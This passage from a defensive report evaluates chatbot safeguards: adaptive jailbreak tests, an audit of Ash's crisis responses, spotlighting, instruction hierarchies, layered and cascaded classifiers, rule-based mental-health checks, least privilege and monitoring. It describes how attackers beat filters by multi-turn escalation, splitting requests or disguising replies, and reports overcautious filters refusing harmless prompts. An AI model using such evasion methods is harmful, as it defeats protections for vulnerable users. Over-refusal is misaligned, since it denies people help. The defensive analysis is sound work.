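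The judge's reliability is also in considerable doubt. The researchers used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, to play the client, revise the attacks and rate the results. When two experts assessed 100 dialogues, their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.39 out of 1, which is only fair. A second judge model from a different developer agreed with the first on 41 to 62 per cent of replies, depending on the model under test. For five of the eight models, that agreement was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The finding that long conversations expose more problems is still plausible, but the differences between models in the top row could easily come from the judge.

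### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every attack in a published collection may work only against those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

A sound test should let the attackers study the defence and revise their attempts after each failure. The attackers should include skilled people as well as programs, and the test report should state how much time, computing power and knowledge of the system they had. Without those details, a low success rate may only mean that the attackers gave up early. They should also try new attacks after every repair, since the repair was designed to stop the old ones.

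For a support chatbot, the number of attempts before the first success is often more useful than the final success rate. An operator has time to notice the pattern and limit the account if an attack usually needs 200 attempts, but monitoring will probably catch it too late if it needs only two.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

An audit can use real conversations instead of invented patients. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from Ash users who had agreed to share data for research. A judge model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's risk classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it and a third settled disagreements.

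| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the risk classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier and sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Crisis resources given by the conversational model | 42 | 35 | 77 |

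The risk classifier missed 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed a risk. Ash's conversational model, which works separately from the classifier, still gave crisis resources in 77 of them. This is good evidence for having two components that can each respond to danger. The other three conversations concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user promised to contact someone but Ash gave no helpline, and in another, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier.

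The September and December columns are not directly comparable. In September, the psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four readings. This was more work than they could sustain, so in December the team required three flags. The change probably hid few failures, because the psychologists found none in the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags. All three failures they found were in conversations with at least three flags.

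The failure rate depends on which conversations are counted. The paper reports a rate of 0.38 per cent, which is three failures out of all 800 flagged conversations. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of these and did not review another 456 because the classifier had already responded. The remaining 80 were confirmed cases that the classifier missed, so the user depended on the conversational model. Among those, the failure rate was 3.75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 per cent.

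The same table shows that the classifier itself missed at least 15 per cent (80 out of 536) of the at-risk conversations that the judge flagged. This minimum assumes that all 456 conversations the classifier detected involved real risk. If some were false alarms, the share it missed was higher.

Slingshot AI was largely auditing its own product, since it employs most of the authors and helped fund another's research. Outsiders also cannot check the transcripts, because of users' privacy. However, the researchers published the three failures and the classifier's misses, and in a further check they hid the software's verdicts from the reviewers. The audit measured whether Ash offered crisis resources, which is easier to count than the quality of the reply or the user's safety afterwards.

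### What no failures in 600 can prove

The main audit could not find risky conversations that both the judge and the classifier had missed, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in each.

The absence of failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If a fraction *p* of all conversations were failures, the chance of seeing none in 600 would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

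(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%

Dividing 3 by the sample size is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The audit therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 1 in 200 conversations involve an at-risk user who receives no crisis resources.

This sounds reassuring mainly because 594 of the 600 conversations contained no risk, so Ash could not have failed in them. Someone in danger needs to know the failure rate among conversations like theirs, and for that the sample size is six. The usual 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so the highest failure rate *f* still compatible with six successes is:

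(1 − *f*)⁶ = 0.025, so *f* ≈ 46%

The same results are therefore compatible with Ash failing almost half of its at-risk users. The two bounds agree because about 1 per cent of conversations were at risk, and 46 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.46 per cent of all conversations. Given the 77 successes in the larger audit, the true failure rate is probably far below 46 per cent, but the random sample cannot establish that.

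A tighter bound requires many more at-risk conversations. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 5 per cent of at-risk users go without resources would take about 60 at-risk conversations with no failures. If one conversation in 100 is at-risk, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 to find that many. A bound of 1 per cent would require reading about 30,000. Having a judge select conversations avoids most of this reading, but the result then depends on how many at-risk conversations the judge misses. The judge caught all six in the random sample, so its miss rate could also be as high as 46 per cent.

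### Everyday risk and determined attackers

Even a very large audit of ordinary users would provide little evidence about attackers. Most users never try to defeat the safeguards, and those who do are probably less likely to share their conversations for research. An audit also weights each kind of message by how often users send it, whereas an attacker looks for any message that works, however rare. A weakness that ordinary users trigger once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 20,000, but an attacker who learned of it could use it every day.

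A high attack success rate is a poor measure of everyday risk because it leaves out how often anyone attempts the attack. To estimate that risk, an operator has to multiply the share of conversations of each kind by the failure rate for that kind.

A 4 per cent failure rate can affect more people than a 95 per cent one if it applies to a more common kind of conversation. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 10,000 contains a skilled attack and 95 per cent of those attacks succeed. That produces about one failure in every 10,000 conversations. If one conversation in 100 involves a user at risk and the chatbot mishandles 4 per cent of those, that produces four. Attacks can quickly become the larger source of failures if one attacker can repeat a successful attempt against thousands of accounts, as the Instagram takeovers showed.

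## Layered defences and limits on what the chatbot may do

Few defences stop every attack, so operators use several in sequence and hope that each catches what the previous one missed. This works well only if the defences fail on different cases. Operators can also assume that an attacker will sometimes manipulate the model, and limit what the attacker can do next.

### Screening the whole conversation

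A precheck that reads the whole conversation can catch gradual escalation and danger that the user disclosed several turns earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries apply the same idea across separate conversations. More context can also reduce false alarms. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the WildGuard filter flagged more than 10 per cent of 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts when it read only the prompt, and fewer than 5 per cent when it also read the reply.

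Letting a filter read the prompt and reply together did not help much against a persistent attacker. The multi-turn method X-Teaming succeeded with 91 of 100 harmful requests against an unprotected Llama-3-8B, and with 95 or 96 when any one of three such filters was added. The increase is probably due to chance, but the filters plainly gave no protection. They also have more text to process as a conversation grows, which adds cost and delay.

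### Marking untrusted text

In a method called spotlighting, software puts markers around outside text before the model receives it, and the operator instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as data. This adds almost no overhead and works well for retrieved documents, because the operator knows which part of the input is untrusted. It works less well against jailbreaks, where the user's whole message is suspect.

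Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested spotlighting on that harder case in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, spotlighting cut the attack success rate on 300 fixed prompts from 34.0 to 20.3 per cent. When an attacking model could make ten attempts at each request, the rate with spotlighting was 56.7 per cent.

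A model might follow instructions inside text that is marked as data. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), an article from the open-source software company Red Hat, describes a research method called ASIDE that builds the distinction between data and instructions into the model itself. The application specifies which tokens are data, and the software rotates the numbers that represent those tokens, so that data and instructions are represented differently throughout the model. The method requires extra training, so an operator who rents a closed model can't add it alone. Red Hat considers it promising but imperfect.

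### Training the model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text by priority. In OpenAI's version, the model provider's rules come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and material returned by tools comes last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with all the instructions ranked above it.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranked rules more reliably when other messages conflict with them. An attacking model wrote conflicting messages and revised them after each failure. Short programs checked whether GPT-5-Mini's replies kept the higher-ranked rule, and training rewarded replies that did. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

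The model resisted 88.2 per cent of attempts by people who adapted their attacks, up from 63.8 per cent, but nearly one in eight still succeeded. The model also became slightly less pleasant to talk to. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a score for how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. That loss would matter more in a support product than in most others.

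Ranking instructions by priority cannot settle a question of fact. A stranger who claims to own an account has not contradicted any instruction, so the ranking does not help the chatbot decide whether the claim is true. Ranking also becomes unreliable when there are many levels. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority and no attacks, and even GPT-5.4 passed only about 40 per cent. A model failed a task if it got any one of several instructions wrong, so this doesn't mean that models obey the wrong source 60 per cent of the time. An operator with many kinds of staff, customer and document should still not expect the model to rank them all correctly.

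### Output checks and layers that fail together

An output check can catch harmful content however the prompt was worded, though it tends to miss false reassurance. It also takes time. Wang and colleagues found that the same filter always added more delay when it had to wait for the model's reply.

How much a second layer adds depends on what it does with the first layer's failures:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

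Suppose two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, together they miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, which is 1 per cent. If the second instead misses half of the attacks the first missed, together they miss 5 per cent. Each layer tested alone has the same score in both cases, so the operator can find out which case applies only by testing the layers together.

Ash's layers complemented each other well, since its conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 at-risk conversations that its classifier had missed. In Wang and colleagues' figures, by contrast, the layers' failures overlapped. Across nine kinds of attack, an average of 23.7 per cent succeeded against the unprotected Llama-3-8B, and a filter called GuardReasoner let 28.0 per cent past. If the model and the filter had failed independently, 6.6 per cent of attacks would have succeeded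 against the two together, but 13.5 per cent did. Nearly all the excess came from X-Teaming, an attack that defeated both.

### GuardrailAgent's second layer

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds two language-model agents to the main model, one to check its input and one to check its output. The input agent compares messages with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. The output agent compares replies with about 900 replies that earlier jailbreaks produced. With ChatGLM3-6B as the main model, the detection rate was 0.931 on input and 0.939 overall.

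The first figure is the share of jailbreak prompts that the input agent flagged, and the second is the share that either agent flagged. The output agent cut the share of missed prompts only from 6.9 to 6.1 per cent. This comparison may slightly understate the output agent's effectiveness, because some of the missed prompts may not have produced anything harmful to detect.

A second test used only prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from the model. The input agent missed 13.7 per cent of them. The output agent caught only 15.9 per cent of the harmful replies to those missed prompts, which brought overall detection to 88.5 per cent.

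The output agent may fail on the same cases as the input agent, or it may simply be weak. Chang and colleagues do not report how many harmful replies it would catch on its own, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. Shared failures are plausible because both agents look for resemblance to known jailbreaks. On two other models, the output agent did somewhat better, catching about a quarter of the prompts the input agent had missed.

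The two agents together take about ten seconds and cost just under one US cent per message. They wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of 1,000 harmless prompts. The price is modest, but ten seconds is a long time for someone in a crisis to wait for a reply.

### A layered defence against repeated attempts

Bayoumi and colleagues built their layered defence from simple parts. It applies spotlighting to the input and adds a reminder of the model's safety duties. The same model then checks its reply in a fresh context that excludes the attacker's arguments, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it classifies the text as harmful.

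| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest failure rate in every column, though on Llama its lead over the reminder alone could be due to chance. Results on the fixed prompts poorly predicted how the other defences would rank against an attacker who could try again. On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting did equally well on the fixed prompts, but spotlighting failed about twice as often as the reminder when the attacker could retry.

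Most of the rise came from the extra attempts rather than from what the attacker learned from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker that never saw the replies defeated the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for one that did. Making refusals vaguer would therefore help an operator little, but limiting attempts might help more if it didn't block distressed users.

On fixed prompts, a second input defence improved on the first by about two percentage points for Qwen, while the output check roughly halved the remaining successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute this difference to the input defences failing on many of the same requests. Of the requests that got past spotlighting, 73 per cent also got past the reminder. The overlap is less striking than it sounds because the reminder failed on 60.3 per cent of all requests.

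An earlier version had a worse form of dependence, because the researchers tried to spare harmless users by applying the input defences only to prompts that a classifier rated risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these produced 73 per cent of the successful attacks. When one layer decides whether the others run, they cannot catch the attacks it misses. The researchers removed this gate, but false refusals of safe prompts designed to resemble harmful ones then rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama.

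### A cheap screen before a costlier one

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content also use one check to decide whether another runs, but with much better results. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers beat it by splitting up requests or disguising replies so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone. The first remedy, a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, was more robust but needed 50% more computing.

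In the final version, a probe on the main model's internal activity monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to a separate classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, and the software combines its score with the classifier's. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
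|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The new system certainly costs less than the previous one. Its gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and would have expected only one or two at the previous system's rate. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions.

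The cascade avoids the problem with Bayoumi and colleagues' gate partly because the probe is nearly as accurate as the classifier behind it. The probe's threshold is also low, so it sends the classifier about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses. The probe and classifier make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, and together they worked better than a pair of ordinary classifiers that used more compute. Operators adding a second check would benefit from one that uses different evidence from the first.

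These results carry over only partly to crisis support. Few people ask a chatbot about weapons, so a classifier can treat the subject as suspicious and still refuse almost nobody. In a crisis service, harmless and dangerous messages share a subject and often the same words, and a refusal can do harm. The layered defence refused 20 to 26 per cent of lookalike prompts, which is probably a better warning for a crisis service than the 0.05 per cent figure, although those prompts were designed to provoke mistakes. The arithmetic of dependent layers applies to any subject, but the error rates and thresholds need measuring again on conversations about distress.

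### Turning clinical judgement into rules

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, designed an output check specifically for mental health. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four rules:

- A reply to someone in crisis, or in a conversation about self-harm, must include a recognised crisis number.
- If distress or impairment is at least moderate, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
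- A reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medicine it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, a reply must not set numerical targets or approve of the behaviour.

To apply them, a language model first answers 16 factual questions about the message and reply. A text search replaces its answer to one of these, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. Fixed logic then determines which rules the reply breaks. For the first rule it is:

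violation = (severity is crisis OR context is self-harm) AND no recognised number in the reply

The software passes the reply, adds a referral or blocks it, and records the facts and rule responsible.

Disagreements between the clinicians during trial labelling helped refine the rules. They differed most on crisis numbers, partly because nobody had specified whether self-injury without suicidal intent should count. One clinician decided that it should, but that disordered eating alone should not. The team added this condition, and a program that proves logical statements confirmed that the exception for disordered eating always holds.

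Lyu and colleagues compared this system with a judge, which was the same language model given the same rules as written text. The two agreed on the outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. Of 65 replies that already had a crisis number, the judge marked 55 as needing one. When asked only whether the reply contained a crisis number, the same model found one in 54 of those 55.

Fixed logic cannot make that error, but the judge did better on several other measures. It raised 23 false crisis alarms on 81 cases, judged against the clinicians' labels, while the rule system raised 39. In 50 plainly harmless conversations, the judge blocked 4 replies and the rule system blocked 22. Each missed 2 of 13 real violations, but 13 is too few to show which system misses fewer. The judge took 4 seconds per conversation and the rule system took 14.

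The rule system's advantage is that staff can trace its mistakes. After a revision, it blocked 16.0 per cent of 500 borderline prompts, up from 6.0 per cent. The researchers found that the new rules had little effect. The increase came mainly from rewording the factual questions, which left the model unsure more often, and the software treated uncertainty as danger. They had not solved this problem, and they conclude that the system is not ready for users. The system also reads only one message and reply, and a reply that gave a British helpline would fail the first rule.

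### What to do when the classifier is unsure

The team itself chose that cautious default, and the clinicians kept it after seeing its drawbacks. The alternatives also had drawbacks. If the software had treated unknown facts as harmless, it would have blocked only 24 of the 500 replies, but it might have let dangerous ones through. If it had sent every uncertain case to a person, it would have diverted 431 of the 500.

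The choice is easier if the product can do something between blocking a reply and letting it pass. Let *p* be the probability that a user is in danger, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of acting needlessly. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed crisis is 99 times as bad as a needless question about safety, the chatbot should ask once *p* passes 1 per cent. If a needless police visit is a third as bad as a missed crisis, the threshold for sending police is 25 per cent. An operator can therefore respond gently to weak signs of crisis and keep drastic steps for strong ones.

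A safe failure would follow the same logic. The chatbot would leave out the detail that could be dangerous, say something kind and specific about what the person has told it, ask whether they are safe, and offer to bring in a human. This avoids refusing the user, and someone who faked distress to obtain dangerous information would get only a supportive conversation.

The best evidence that such replies are feasible comes from Areias and colleagues. Once their software confirms a risk, it gives the main model a clinical protocol based on established methods for assessing suicide risk and planning for safety. The protocol made proper responses to risk much more common without noticeably damaging rapport with either model, although the psychologists often disagreed about rapport. All the patients were simulated and none was an attacker, so the study does not show that the approach withstands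 manipulation.

Even a gentle response, such as adding a referral, loses its value if everyone gets it. Lyu and colleagues' system added a referral to 364 of the 500 replies, and users would soon learn to skip a line that appears that often.

### Limiting the damage

Every defence up to this point tries to make harmful replies or actions less likely. Least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access its task requires, limits the harm when manipulation succeeds. The two affect different parts of the same product:

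expected damage = number of attempts × success rate × damage per success

Detecting attacks lowers their success rate, but even an attack that works 1 per cent of the time will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. If the payment system refuses any refund above £50 per account, a successful attack costs at most £50, however the message is worded.

Outside authorisation works in the same way, and a working email check would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. It adds little delay and raises no false alarms about tone. However, it turns away some legitimate owners and does not stop attacks that misuse the customer's own access, as in the bunq case.

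Red Hat describes two ways to restrict an agent. The first is Tim Kellogg's rule that no agent should have all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change records or send data out. In the second, an agent without privileges reads the untrusted text and fills in a form that accepts only fixed types of answer, such as a date or an order number. A privileged agent then acts on the form without seeing the original text, and the form has no field that could hold a planted instruction. It would still accept a false order number, so the server must also check who is making the request.

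The objection to strict limits is that they remove much of what makes the product useful. An account-support chatbot's job is to read strangers' messages, look up private records and change them, which Kellogg's rule forbids. Red Hat concedes that forms can strip out context the second agent needs, and that engineers have to design the separation separately for each application. A customer with an unusual problem is likely to suffer most, because the form may have no field for it.

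The objection is weaker when the limits apply to particular actions. A chatbot can explain a bill, find a lost order or start a reset to a registered address under light controls, but require stronger proof of identity before changing that address. Least privilege helps less when a chatbot only talks. It can keep records private, but the worst harm comes from what the chatbot says, and permission settings cannot prevent bad advice. Mental health products therefore depend more on detection and good responses, while account-support products depend more on permissions.

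### Human review

A person can decide cases that no fixed rule covers, such as a message that could be either a joke or a farewell, but review takes staff time. If a service with 1,000 conversations a day diverted the same share as the 431 in 500, and each review took five minutes, staff would spend about 72 hours a day on review. Those 500 prompts were deliberately borderline, so ordinary traffic would need less.

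Review is also less independent when it relies on information from the chatbot. A reviewer who reads the chatbot's summary of a manipulated conversation may repeat the chatbot's mistake, as can happen with any layers that depend on each other.

### Monitoring and rapid repair

Some attacks will succeed, so the remaining defence is to notice them quickly and stop the next one. Chang and colleagues automated part of this. When the output agent catches a jailbreak that the input agent missed, the software adds the prompt to the input agent's collection. The input agent started with an empty collection, and its detection rate rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 hostile prompts.

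Most of that gain was against attacks that reuse a template. The agent improved much less against methods that rewrite the prompt each time. The loop also learns only from failures that the output agent detects, and in the test on confirmed jailbreaks it detected fewer than one in six. User reports, failed tool calls and staff reviews can reveal some of the failures it misses. RerouteGuard, the classifier that protects routers, would need similar updates as new manipulations appear.

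Quick repairs can introduce new errors, as Lyu and colleagues found when they reworded their questions. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because its collection of jailbreaks, gathered automatically from public sources, included an ordinary trip-planning prompt. In a crisis service, the same kind of mistake could make the filter flag common descriptions of distress. Someone should check each new entry before the update reaches users.
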